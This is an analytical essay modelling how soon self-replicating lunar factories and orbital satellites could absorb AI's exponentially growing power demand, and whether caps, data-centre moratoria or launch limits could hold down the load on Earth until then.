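None of these designs accounts for the possibility of millions of AI engineers working on the problem. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody considers this possibility for any future technology. People who expect an AI boom have studied how capable AI could become, and engineers have studied what physics allows, but few people combine the two. The essay quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft near the speed of light a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs gets to work. It proposes testing claims like this by defining one technology exactly, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating the time or resources they would need.

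Epoch AI could name only one public example, Binder's solar power system. It praises Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation as engineering, but that calculation contains no assumptions about how many AIs work on the design or how fast they think. The essay also gives some reason to take such exercises seriously, noting that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Even in those cases, the calculation showed what was possible but not when it would happen, which is the harder half of the question here.

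A lunar seed is a good candidate for the three steps. Suppose AI workers match the best human engineers and companies can run as many as they like. Suppose also that developing the seed takes eight rounds, each with 18 months of design and six months to build the equipment, fly it and test it on the Moon.

| Speed of design work | Length of one round | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 24 months | 16 years |
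| 10 times faster | 8 months | 5 years |
| Instant | 6 months | 4 years |

Making the engineers ten times faster saves 11 years, and making them infinitely fast saves only about one more. After that, progress depends on how long the tests take, which could also shrink. AI workers on Earth could run the equipment directly, because a signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. The trip there takes a few days, and testing a machine through a full lunar day and night takes a month. If rockets flew often and factories had the hardware ready, a round of testing might take two months, and one flight could carry dozens of competing designs.

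AI engineers could also replace some of the tests with simulations and vacuum-chamber experiments. These would help least with problems nobody has measured, such as how lunar dust wears out a bearing over several years, or how molten metal behaves in a 3D printer in a sixth of Earth's gravity. Accelerated tests can imitate years of wear, but someone has to check them against real wear at least once.

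The last test can't go faster than the factory, because engineers have to let a seed make a copy to show that it can. In the NASA design, that takes a year, after a year of setting up. A successful test is also the first doubling, so it doesn't delay growth. A failed one could waste most of a year, though AI workers could watch every machine and fix many faults along the way.

The table combines the three parts, using illustrative figures, for a factory that grows until it can make a terawatt of satellites a year. In the fast case, AI engineers are excellent, chips are imported and factories double every three months, faster than in any of the lunar designs. In the middle case, factories double every year, as in the NASA study. In the slow case, AI has little influence, reaching closure takes the 20 years given by Metzger and colleagues, and factories double every two years.

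| Years needed | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop and land the seed | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Get close to closure | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 19 doublings from 100 tonnes | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| Total | 9 | 31 | 78 |
| Total with a 100,000-tonne seed | 6 | 21 | 58 |

Better engineers shorten the times in the first two rows most. The time in the third depends on machines that dig, melt and assemble. AI can help there by designing machines that copy themselves faster, as Binder expects it to on Earth. Space adds delays, such as the lunar night and the wait for imports, so a factory on the Moon would probably double more slowly than one with the same technology on Earth.

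Starting with a heavier seed is a simpler way to save time, as the bottom row shows. A seed a thousand times as heavy needs ten fewer doublings, which saves ten years in the middle case. Landing 100,000 tonnes on the Moon would take about 2,700 Starship flights, because roughly four times that mass has to reach low orbit, most of it fuel for the rest of the trip. That is a hundredth of the flights needed to launch a terawatt of finished satellites from Earth. The early designers kept their seeds small because launches were expensive. If Starship becomes cheap and SpaceX can fly it thousands of times a year, a heavy seed that still imports its chips would probably be the quickest way to start.

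## How much of the growth would fall on Earth before space capacity arrives?

Nearly all of the growth would fall on Earth unless space industry starts with far more equipment than the published designs propose or grows much faster than AI does on Earth. A simple model illustrates why, but its results are not forecasts.

Suppose that AI's power use on Earth and the mass of a self-replicating space industry both start growing today, with the same doubling time. AI starts at 30 gigawatts, the full-load demand of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Space industry starts with a 100-tonne seed and makes its own weight in goods each year, so it has to grow 410,000-fold, to 41 million tonnes, before it can build 1 terawatt of AI satellites a year. AI on Earth grows by the same factor in the same time, so the doubling time cancels out:

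AI power on Earth when space industry reaches its target = AI power today × target mass ÷ seed mass

| Seed | Doublings to reach the target | AI power on Earth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 18.6 | 12 petawatts |
| 10,000 tonnes | 12.0 | 120 terawatts |
| 100,000 tonnes | 8.7 | 12 terawatts |
| 1 million tonnes | 5.4 | 1.2 terawatts |

Twelve petawatts is about twice what solar panels could generate if they covered all of Earth's land. If AI populations and space industry both grew faster, that load would arrive sooner, but its size would not change. Starting with a seed ten times as heavy would cut the load on Earth to a tenth.

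### What the model leaves out

Earth could not supply 12 petawatts, because its ceiling is somewhere between 100 terawatts and 1 petawatt. AI would reach that range after 12 to 15 doublings, when an industry that grew from a 100-tonne seed would still have four to seven doublings to go. So AI would fill the available capacity on Earth and then have to wait for capacity in space.

The target is also too low by the time space industry reaches it. If AI uses 12 petawatts and doubles every year, it needs another 12 petawatts over the next year, and factories that build 1 terawatt of satellites can meet less than a ten-thousandth of that. The gap is about as large in the first year, when a 100-tonne factory could make satellites for about 2.4 megawatts of AI while AI on Earth adds 30 gigawatts, some 12,000 times as much. If both keep the same doubling time, that ratio never changes, so space industry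 can take over the growth only if AI on Earth grows more slowly or Earth sends equipment to space.

The model also counts the factories' output twice, once as new factories and once as satellites. A factory that uses all its output to copy itself can't make satellites, and one that splits its output evenly grows at half the speed. The owners would probably concentrate on copying until the industry was large and then switch to satellites, which would delay relief further.

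Lighter satellites would reduce the load on Earth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's estimate that a million tons of satellites could carry 100 gigawatts of computing, or 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, a quarter of the weight assumed here. At that weight, the target would fall to 10 million tonnes and the load on Earth to 3 petawatts, which is still well above the ceiling.

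Finally, the model counts only the power that AI chips use. It omits the factories that make the chips, robots and power stations, which would also have to grow. If lunar factories imported their chips, supplying 1 terawatt of satellites a year would take about 30 chip plants on Earth, each the size of Musk's planned Terafab.

### A late start, different speeds and help from Earth

Space industry will start late because its seed does not exist yet, and each AI doubling time of delay doubles the peak power demand on Earth. If the AI population doubles every year, eight years spent developing the seed would multiply that peak by 256. For a 10,000-tonne seed, the peak would rise from 120 terawatts to 31 petawatts.

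Growth on Earth may also start late, because reaching many terawatts requires a much larger industry and, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows, today's economy cannot switch to rapid growth at once. If space industry stays on schedule, each doubling time of delay in AI growth on Earth halves the peak demand there. A shortage of power stations could therefore reduce interim demand even if space technology did not improve.

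Differences in speed matter even more. The ratio of the two doubling times becomes an exponent:

AI power on Earth = AI power today × (target mass ÷ seed mass)^(doubling time in space ÷ doubling time on Earth)

If AI doubles every year and space industry every six months, the exponent is one-half. The factor of 410,000 becomes its square root, 640, and AI on Earth reaches 19 terawatts, as much energy as the world now uses in all forms. If space industry instead takes two years to double, the exponent is 2 and AI on Earth reaches an absurd figure of about 5 million petawatts.

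Even at 19 terawatts, though, AI's power use would grow by 19 terawatts a year, while space factories would add only one. If AI doubles every year, the table shows how much power it would use on Earth when satellites made in space first match its yearly growth.

| Doubling time in space | 100-tonne seed | 10,000-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Never | Never |
| 9 months | More than all the sunlight that strikes Earth | 56 petawatts |
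| 6 months | 370 terawatts | 3.7 terawatts |
| 3 months | 0.7 terawatts | 0.15 terawatts |

These figures assume that each tonne of factory still produces one tonne a year. Factories that double every three months would have to produce more than that, which would reduce the number of doublings needed by another one or two.

So space industry has to grow about twice as fast as AI on Earth, and even that leaves a very large load on Earth if the seed is small. One physical reason it might grow that fast is that sunlight is steadier in orbit. By Forethought's figures, a solar panel there would recover the energy used in its manufacture three to five times as fast as one on the ground. That is a big advantage if energy limits growth, but it helps little if the limit is chips, bearings or repairs.

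Earth can also keep sending equipment after the seed lands. If both sides double every year, a 100-tonne seed followed by 100 tonnes of machines every year is equivalent to a seed about two and a half times as heavy. The peak falls from 12 petawatts to 5. Shipments that double every year do much more. If *s* is the first year's rate of shipment, the industry's mass after *t* years is:

mass = (seed + *s* × *t*) × 2^*t*

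With a seed of 100 tonnes and shipments that start at 100 tonnes a year, space industry reaches its target after 14.7 years instead of 18.6. At that point, AI on Earth would be using about 0.8 petawatts, and Earth would be sending 2.6 million tonnes of machinery to the Moon each year, or about 70,000 Starship flights. The number of rockets would therefore have to grow as fast as the number of factories.

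Launching finished satellites from Earth requires no seed. Musk says that "there is a path to launching 1TW/year from Earth." *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises the public roadmap as about 1 gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, rising to about 1 terawatt a year within several years. That is ten doublings. If AI's power needs keep doubling every year and SpaceX reaches a terawatt a year in 2032, its launches could absorb about half of that year's growth. If it gets there in 2035, when AI's yearly growth would be eight times as large, they could absorb only about a fifteenth.

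### Three cases

The next table assumes that AI power doubles every year and uses the illustrative fast, middle and slow timelines for a lunar factory that starts from 100 tonnes. Where AI would reach the Earth ceiling before space capacity arrives, the table gives a range from 100 terawatts to 1 petawatt. The land figures are for solar panels with storage. The metal figures are for the short-lived solar power system that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes, including its batteries and cables. The last row assumes that recycling loses 5% of the copper each year.

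| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until factories in space can make 1 terawatt of satellites a year | 9 | 31 | 78 |
| AI power on Earth by then | 15 terawatts | 100 terawatts to 1 petawatt | 100 terawatts to 1 petawatt |
| Years at the ceiling | None | 16 to 19 | 63 to 66 |
| Land | 520,000 km² | 3.4 to 34 million km² | 3.4 to 34 million km² |
| Copper in use | 14 million tonnes | 88 to 884 million tonnes | 88 to 884 million tonnes |
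| Nickel in use | 4 million tonnes | 26 to 259 million tonnes | 26 to 259 million tonnes |
| Iron in use | 420 million tonnes | 2.8 to 28 billion tonnes | 2.8 to 28 billion tonnes |
| Copper lost at the ceiling | None | 80 to 710 million tonnes | 290 million to 2.8 billion tonnes |

In the fast case, AI needs solar panels covering an area about the size of Spain. Space factories that double every three months would match AI's yearly growth about 16 months later, when AI on Earth would be using 38 terawatts, twice what the world uses now. That would be an enormous building programme, but limits on land, metals and heat would not prevent it.

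The middle and slow cases have the same peak because Earth can't supply any more. Once AI reaches that ceiling, further delay in building space capacity prolongs the peak without raising it, so most of the harm comes from how long the peak lasts. Over 63 years at 1 petawatt, recycling losses alone would use 2.8 billion tonnes of copper, nearly twice the listed resources, so the system would have to switch to other metals.

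Space capacity would not relieve Earth immediately in the middle case either. If AI on Earth has stopped growing at 100 terawatts, the first terawatt of satellites adds only 1%. With output doubling every year, space would need six or seven more years to run as much AI as Earth, or about ten if Earth had stopped at 1 petawatt.

Starting with 100,000 tonnes improves all three cases. In the fast case, AI on Earth would be using only 2 terawatts when the target was reached. In the middle case, the wait at the ceiling would fall to between six and nine years. In the slow case, the wait would still be more than 40 years.

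The slow case doesn't fit well with yearly doubling, however, because it assumes that AI gives engineers little help, and companies would have less reason to build 100 terawatts of such AI. If AI power instead doubled every three years, as the International Energy Agency expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to do until 2030, AI would use only 0.24 terawatts after nine years and 39 terawatts after 31. It would reach the ceiling after 35 to 45 years, so only the slow case would involve a wait for space capacity.

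Demand might also level off much earlier. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) suggests that AI-related power demand could eventually approach 1 terawatt worldwide. That is only five doublings from 30 gigawatts, and supplying it with solar power would take an area a little larger than Belgium. If growth stopped there, Earth could support it indefinitely, and whether to build industry in space would depend on cost.

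### Why Earth would probably fill first

Machines that can copy themselves on the Moon or an asteroid could almost certainly do it on Earth too, where they would have air, water, spare parts and people to repair them. People who expect space to absorb the growth often have such machines in mind. Earth also has a head start, because it already makes about 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. That is 20 million times the weight of a 100-tonne seed, the first set of machines sent to space, so the seed would have to double about 24 times to weigh as much.

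An industrial explosion would start from the 19 terawatts the world already uses, not from AI's 30 gigawatts. Industry would then need only 2.4 doublings to reach 100 terawatts and 5.7 to reach 1 petawatt. A fully automated economy could double about once a year by Binder's basic estimate, or every four to eight months by the faster estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Even with a slower first doubling, Earth could fill within a decade of full automation. A lunar industry that doubled as fast would need a seed of about 780,000 tonnes to reach 1 terawatt of satellites a year before Earth reached 1 petawatt. Landing that much would take about 21,000 Starship flights.

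Carl Shulman's argument about heat in his 80,000 Hours interview implies the same order of events, because industry would move into space only after it reached Earth's limits.

*Which occurs first* describes a bet against Gabe Weil, a professor, that humanity would build a Dyson sphere before real economic output grew fivefold. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and the post defines it as total power use above 17 exawatts, about 100 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. One commenter objected that building one would mean far more than fivefold growth. That is true of physical output, which would have to double about 20 times. It may not hold for GDP, which depends on prices, because the price of machinery could collapse as robots made more of it.

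The head-start argument assumes that people allow industry to fill the Earth, and that whoever controls the industry wants it to. A country or company that has fallen behind on Earth might prefer to invest in space, where a rival has no lead yet. The investment would have to be very large, because the early doublings in space add almost nothing and give a richer rival time to follow.

### Why growth might move outward early

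Companies look beyond Earth before it is full because they compare the cost and delay of each new site, and building on Earth is already slow in some places. Forethought reports that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically waited about five years for a grid connection. It also cites an industry tracker's count of $98 billion of US data-centre projects blocked or delayed by local opposition by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and can then launch the same design repeatedly, while each data centre on the ground needs its own local approvals.

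On this evidence, Forethought thinks it credible that much or even most of the new computing capacity built in the 2030s could go to space. But it also finds that no limit on Earth is binding yet. xAI got a large site in Memphis running in 122 days by bringing in its own gas turbines, and other companies can do the same at a higher cost.

Forethought's forecast assumes no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and this explains much of the disagreement. If AI's power needs keep doubling every year, they will grow by nearly 1,000 gigawatts in 2031, and the 4 gigawatts launched that year in the slow scenario would be less than half a percent of that growth. The fast scenario's 100 gigawatts would be about a tenth of the total at the end of 2030. Orbit can take most of the growth in the 2030s only if growth on Earth slows a great deal,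 in which case there would be little need for relief on Earth.

Moving to space early also releases heat on Earth. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that a launched data centre has to run long enough to offset the heat its rocket released. If the rocket's fuel held as much energy as the chips use in five months, a satellite in low orbit would take between five and ten months to offset its launch if it replaced a nuclear-powered data centre. It would never do so if it replaced one powered by desert solar panels, because the satellite adds more heat to Earth than the panels do. In a high orbit, where almost none of its heat reaches Earth, the satellite would offset its launch in a little over four months even if it replaced a data centre powered by desert solar panels, or longer if reaching that orbit took much more fuel.

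Zhu and Zhu treat ground-based solar power as safe because it only redirects sunlight that would have reached Earth anyway. They overlook the extra light that dark panels absorb, but they are right that nuclear and fossil power add more heat. Early launches therefore reduce Earth's heat load the most if they replace nuclear or fossil power and go to high orbits, although current plans are for low orbits.

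### A boom on fossil fuels

Competition could also delay computing's move to space. Forethought speculates that the pressure to grow in an industrial explosion might lead countries to burn oil and gas aggressively, which would give Earth a one-time boost.

The temptation to burn fossil fuels could be strong. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that with today's technology, robots in place of workers and factories on wartime hours, an economy that burns fossil fuels could grow at up to 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. The same economy on solar power could grow at 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months. After two years, the first would be ten times its original size and the second only 2.6 times. If two rival countries started at the same size and one chose solar power while the other burned gas, the second would then have an economy almost four times as large.

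Earth has enough fuel for this growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists gas resources of 27,400 exajoules and coal resources of 578,000. If world energy use doubled every year and all of it came from gas, growth from 19 to 100 terawatts would use about 3,700 exajoules, less than a seventh of the gas. Burning that much would release roughly 210 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five years of present emissions, and warm the planet by around a tenth of a degree.

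The first few doublings would do surprisingly little damage relative to the growth they produced. Staying at 100 terawatts would be much worse, since each year would add almost as much carbon dioxide as all the growth up to that level had, and natural gas would run out in seven or eight years. Going on to 1 petawatt with coal would release more than 4 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide and add nearly 2 °C of warming, and each further year at that level would add more than 1 °C.

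A fossil boom is therefore plausible for two or three doublings, but fossil fuels probably could not sustain industry at the ceiling. The boom might not delay space industry by long, and the extra factories could build rockets and heavy seeds. But even a short delay would greatly increase the load on Earth, which more than triples at the fossil growth rate with each year that companies put off the move.

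### How long would relief last?

The Sun gives off energy in all directions, and Earth intercepts very little of it. That fraction is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

π × (Earth's radius)² ÷ (4π × (distance to the Sun)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Sun's total output is therefore about 2.2 billion times what Earth receives, a difference of only 31 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take at different growth rates.

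| Rate of growth | Doubling time | Time for 31 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recent power needs | 1 year | 31 years |
| AI-focused data centres in the IEA's projection | 3 years | 93 years |
| AI electricity demand in Nachtrieb and Smith's model | 4.6 years | 143 years |
| World energy use over the past 75 years | 29 years | 900 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith give 133 years instead of 143 because they round their figures. Their growth rate of 15% a year seems to cover all data centres, not only those for AI, which helps explain why it is so much lower than the rate in the first row. Smith works for Blue Origin, which has an interest in moving industry off Earth, but the calculation is simple geometry and doesn't depend on that interest.

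The Sun's whole output is 31 doublings above all the sunlight that strikes Earth, but the Earth ceiling is far lower than that sunlight. The Sun's output is about 38 doublings above 1 petawatt and about 42 above 100 terawatts. At one doubling a year, space might therefore allow around 40 more years of growth, if someone could build collectors around the entire Sun that quickly.

Other stars would hardly extend it. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so to keep power growing at a steady rate, the edge of the settled region has to move outward at this speed:

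speed = growth rate × distance from the Sun ÷ 3

At one doubling a year, the edge of the expanding region would have to move at the speed of light once it was 4.3 light-years away, about as far as the nearest star. Growth would have to slow almost as soon as it left the solar system. At 15% a year, the edge could spread about 20 light-years before it reached the same limit. Nachtrieb and Smith write that galactic expansion would allow a few centuries of growth, but their coefficients for that rate give only about 33 years of growth after the Sun's full output is in use.

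Space could still provide useful relief. A 2-billion-fold increase in capacity is vast if growth slows, and even 40 years would be enough time to change how copying works. But more room can't solve the problem for good while the population keeps doubling.

### Would AI leave the land it had taken?

Even if all further growth happened in space, Earth could remain as crowded as before. Shulman's argument that heat would push industry off the planet explains why new computers would go elsewhere, but not why owners would switch off the ones already on Earth.

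Physically, much of the load could disappear quickly. The short-lived solar panels in *The AI Industrial Explosion* would fail within about a year if their owners stopped replacing them, and the waste heat would stop when the machines shut down. But carbon dioxide from a fossil fuel boom would remain, and the richest ores would stay depleted.

Many owners would send new data centres to orbit but keep refilling their old ones on Earth with new chips until the buildings wore out, which Forethought assumes takes 20 years. In Forethought's cheapest case for orbit, everything except servers and chips costs $4.7 billion per gigawatt over five years. A site on Earth needs new chips just as often, but its owner has already paid for the building and will keep using it as long as power, repairs and staff cost less than $4.7 billion over the same period. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity would cost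 $2.6 billion.

Rent would not make AI operators give up the land either. With storage, a gigawatt of solar power takes about 3,400 hectares. If staying on Earth saved an operator $1 billion over five years, about 3% of the total cost, it could pay up to $59,000 a year for each hectare. American farmers pay around $400 a year to rent a hectare of cropland. AI operators would outbid farmers by a wide margin until the cost of computing in space fell almost to the cost of running a paid-off site on Earth.

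Efficiency gains have the same weakness. Zhu and Zhu describe a path on which society saves energy through AI and then uses all the saved energy to run more AI, so total energy use returns to its starting level. They attribute this to the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper use of a resource raises demand for it. Similarly, if new satellites made AI work cheaper, people might find more uses for it, including robots that have to be on Earth.

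AI would be most likely to give up land that people wanted and could afford to buy back. If growth had made people very rich, that could include farmland, coasts and the land around cities. Few people would bid for remote desert, so solar farms there would probably stay.

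## Could rules hold demand on Earth down until then?

Rules could greatly reduce demand on Earth, but only if nearly every country with AI chips followed them. If AI's power use grew by 20% a year instead of doubling every year, it would reach about 1% of present world energy use after a ten-year wait for space capacity, instead of 160%. Present rules are much narrower, and mostly limit where companies can build data centres and how often SpaceX can launch.

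### What a rule could limit

A government could limit the number of AI copies. That would address the Malthusian worry most directly, but it would do the least to limit energy use. A company with a fixed number of AI workers could give each one a larger model or more time to reason, and use as much power as before. Inspectors would also have to know what every chip was running.

Power is easier to measure than compute, and a cap on power limits the load directly. Halving the power that companies may use at the end of the wait halves the peak load. A limit on compute growth is stricter than the same percentage limit on power growth, because chips get about 40% more calculations out of each joule every year. If compute could grow by only 20% a year, its power use would fall by about 14% a year.

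Limits on land would cap how much solar power AI could use on Earth, but wouldn't slow its growth before it reached the cap. If governments opened 1% of the world's land to AI's solar farms, those farms could supply about 44 terawatts with storage. AI that doubled its power use every year would reach that limit in ten and a half years. Opening half as much land would halve the limit, and AI would reach it a year sooner. But companies could switch to nuclear reactors, which need far less space, so land rules protect particular places better than they restrain total demand.

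A limit on launches doesn't lower demand on Earth and can raise the peak there by delaying relief.

### A cap during a ten-year wait

Suppose that space capacity will be ready in ten years and that AI starts from 30 gigawatts, the full-load demand of the chips sold by the end of 2025. The table compares yearly doubling with a worldwide cap of 20% annual growth. The figures are illustrative and use the same land, copper and satellite weights as the uncapped scenarios.

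| | Doubling every year | 20% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI power on Earth after ten years | 31 terawatts | 0.19 terawatts |
| Land for solar power with storage | 1 million km² | 6,300 km² |
| Copper in use | 27 million tonnes | 0.16 million tonnes |
| Further growth in the eleventh year | 31 terawatts | 37 gigawatts |
| Starship flights to put that growth in orbit | 8.4 million | 10,000 |

The cap reduces the land needed from the size of Egypt to about the size of Delaware. It also makes demand on Earth much easier to relieve. At ten thousand flights a year, the launch rate in Forethought's fast scenario for orbital computing, rockets from Earth could carry all the further growth without a factory on the Moon, at least until the first satellites wore out.

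The cap would hold back AI work less than these figures suggest. While chips and software keep improving at recent rates, the number of AI workers would grow about fivefold a year under the cap, compared with 8.4-fold without it. A capped population would take a little over 13 years to reach the size an uncapped one would reach in ten. If those improvements stopped, though, the population could grow only as fast as its power supply, doubling every 3.8 years.

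A cap might also delay space industry, because fewer AI engineers would work on it and AI companies would have less money to invest. But only a very long delay would cancel the benefit. If AI's power use grew 20% a year, it would take 38 years to reach 31 terawatts.

The cap may not change much. The International Energy Agency projects a tripling for AI-focused data centres in five years, or growth of about 25% a year. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would become 270 after ten years, compared with 186 under the cap. The cap would therefore matter mostly if the recent doubling continued.

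### Why a country might refuse to hold back

The main objection to any such cap is that those who keep to it may lose to those who don't. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. He writes that even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from getting the robots and AI, because at least one would accept them.

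A fourfold lead would matter less if it faded. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains how it could grow instead. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But once a country can turn output into more workers as well as more machines, he expects growth to speed up as its economy gets larger. In his simplest model, which leaves out trade and copying between countries, the growth rate is proportional to output:

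output after *t* years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × *t*)

Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another and growing at 10% a year, while the smaller one is growing at 5%. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after five years and eleven times after nine. The formula gives the larger country infinite output after ten years, so the formula can only describe growth before some limit slows it.

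Space could then make the lead permanent. If growth were confined to Earth, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. But if it took resources in space in proportion to its economy while it still had 90% of world output, it could keep 90% of a far larger total. This is a particular problem for a cap meant to last until industry can expand into space, because a country that complied might have the smallest share just when shares became permanent.

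The research organisation RAND calls such a lead a "decisive economic advantage" and describes falling behind as essentially permanent. The military stakes could also be high. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that having twice a rival's output would amount to a 30-year lead in technology.

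Davidson applies the argument to companies too. A company with $1 trillion of factories and machines would need about nine doublings to overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If it had a monopoly on the best AI for only nine months, its factories would have to double every month. He considers this unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

A few countries outside the cap could undo much of its effect. The next table assumes that members keep to 20% growth while everyone else doubles every year.

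| Share of today's AI power under the cap | AI power on Earth after ten years | When outsiders overtake members |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19 terawatts | Never |
| 99% | 0.49 terawatts | After 9 years |
| 90% | 3.2 terawatts | After 4.3 years |
| 50% | 15 terawatts | At once |

If the cap covers 90% of AI power, the load after ten years is still only about a tenth of what it would be without a cap. The members' problem is political, because they start with nine times as much AI power as the outsiders and lose that lead in a little over four years, well before space capacity arrives.

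### What could make a cap hold

Outsiders can double their AI power only if they can get the chips. No country makes advanced chips alone, so one that lost access to its suppliers would have to rebuild many steps of production. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. He notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output and restrict sales of AI chips to rivals. He sees this as a way for them to outgrow authoritarian countries, but the same controls could help enforce a cap. The controls would be less effective late in a long wait, after outsiders had built their own chip industries.

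Davidson's main doubt about his own argument also weakens the case against restraint. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. If an American AI told workers in a German factory how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

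A country that held back for a few years might catch up later, unless a rival had already taken the best resources in space. An agreement on how to share those resources would remove much of the reason to break a cap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory beyond Earth, but it leaves open how they should divide what they mine there.

Cheating on a scale that mattered would also be hard to hide. A solar farm that powers a 1-gigawatt data centre day and night covers about 34 square kilometres, and Epoch AI already tracks the largest data centres with satellite images. In the example where 99% of AI power is under the cap, the outsiders have about 300 gigawatts after ten years. Hiding that much would take about 6,000 buildings of 50 megawatts each.

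Countries sometimes give up growth to protect land. Many ban mines in their national parks, and an international agreement signed in 1991 bans mining in Antarctica. Such restraint can last for decades, but these examples are weak evidence here because the countries gave up far less than they would by staying out of an industrial explosion. Public pressure may also weaken. Binder argues that governments answer to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could end both needs.

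The competition argument is therefore stronger against one country holding back alone for decades than against a short cap that the main chip-making countries enforce together. Such a cap would be most likely to work if it began while there were still few chip makers.

### Moratoria on data centres

Most rules already in force come from people who object to a particular site. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

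At Forethought's five-year cost for a site with grid power, $130 billion would pay for about 3.5 gigawatts with chips, or three times as much without them. Doubling yearly from 30 gigawatts adds 30 gigawatts in the first year, so losing $130 billion in projects every quarter would matter. But a delayed project may still open later or elsewhere. Estimates also differ widely. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's summary from August, reports only $64 billion in projects that local bans and restrictions have blocked or delayed.

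On 14 July 2026, New York became the first US state to pause new large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. The pause lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were waiting for grid connections in the state. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026) reports that by early December a stricter bill was on its way to the governor.

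Other states have done less or acted later. Maine's legislature passed a pause on projects of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it in April (Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* describes the bill). Texas governor Greg Abbott issued a moratorium in August, according to *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Moran, 2026). Oregon banned projects involving state land. Its governor then asked the environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. In October, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year pause there.

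Most restrictions are local. S&P Global cites a July count of 54 local moratoria by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. These places are still few in a country with more than 3,000 counties. Where a rule limits size, a company could avoid it by splitting a large site into smaller ones, so Montgomery County in Maryland applies its 25-megawatt threshold to groups of facilities as well as single ones.

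Grid operators limit growth without intending to set AI policy. The utility AEP Ohio refused new data-centre connections until July 2025. Companies often install gas turbines to avoid waiting for a connection, so a queue may slow construction without reducing energy use, and may increase emissions.

A one-year worldwide pause would halve AI's peak load on Earth if work on space industry continued. A pause in one state would do much less. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may move to neighbouring states with weaker protections, so it calls for a federal moratorium. Developers could respond to a federal rule by moving abroad, although that is harder than moving to the next state.

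### Licences for rockets and satellites

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how many rockets companies can launch from each US site. The 145 Starship launches a year that Forethought cites are the total for all of Starship's approved sites, including 25 at Starbase, in Texas. According to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), SpaceX wants to raise the Starbase limit to 100 and later to 456. The agency has only begun its review. Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) reports that the FAA is taking comments until 7 December and will then prepare a draft study.

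If the limits at other sites stayed the same, the total would rise to 220 and then 576. The table shows what SpaceX could do with those launches if it used them all for one purpose. The last column is for the 100,000-tonne seed that would save a lunar industry ten doublings, which takes about 2,700 flights to land.

| Starship launches a year | AI computing sent to orbit each year | Time to land a 100,000-tonne seed |
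|---|---|---|
| 145 (present limit) | 0.5 gigawatts | 19 years |
| 220 | 0.8 gigawatts | 12 years |
| 576 | 2.1 gigawatts | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 36 gigawatts | 3 months |

The present limit doesn't slow SpaceX yet, but it could matter a great deal later. A heavy seed saves ten years when factories double every year, so spending an extra 14 years landing it would more than cancel that saving.

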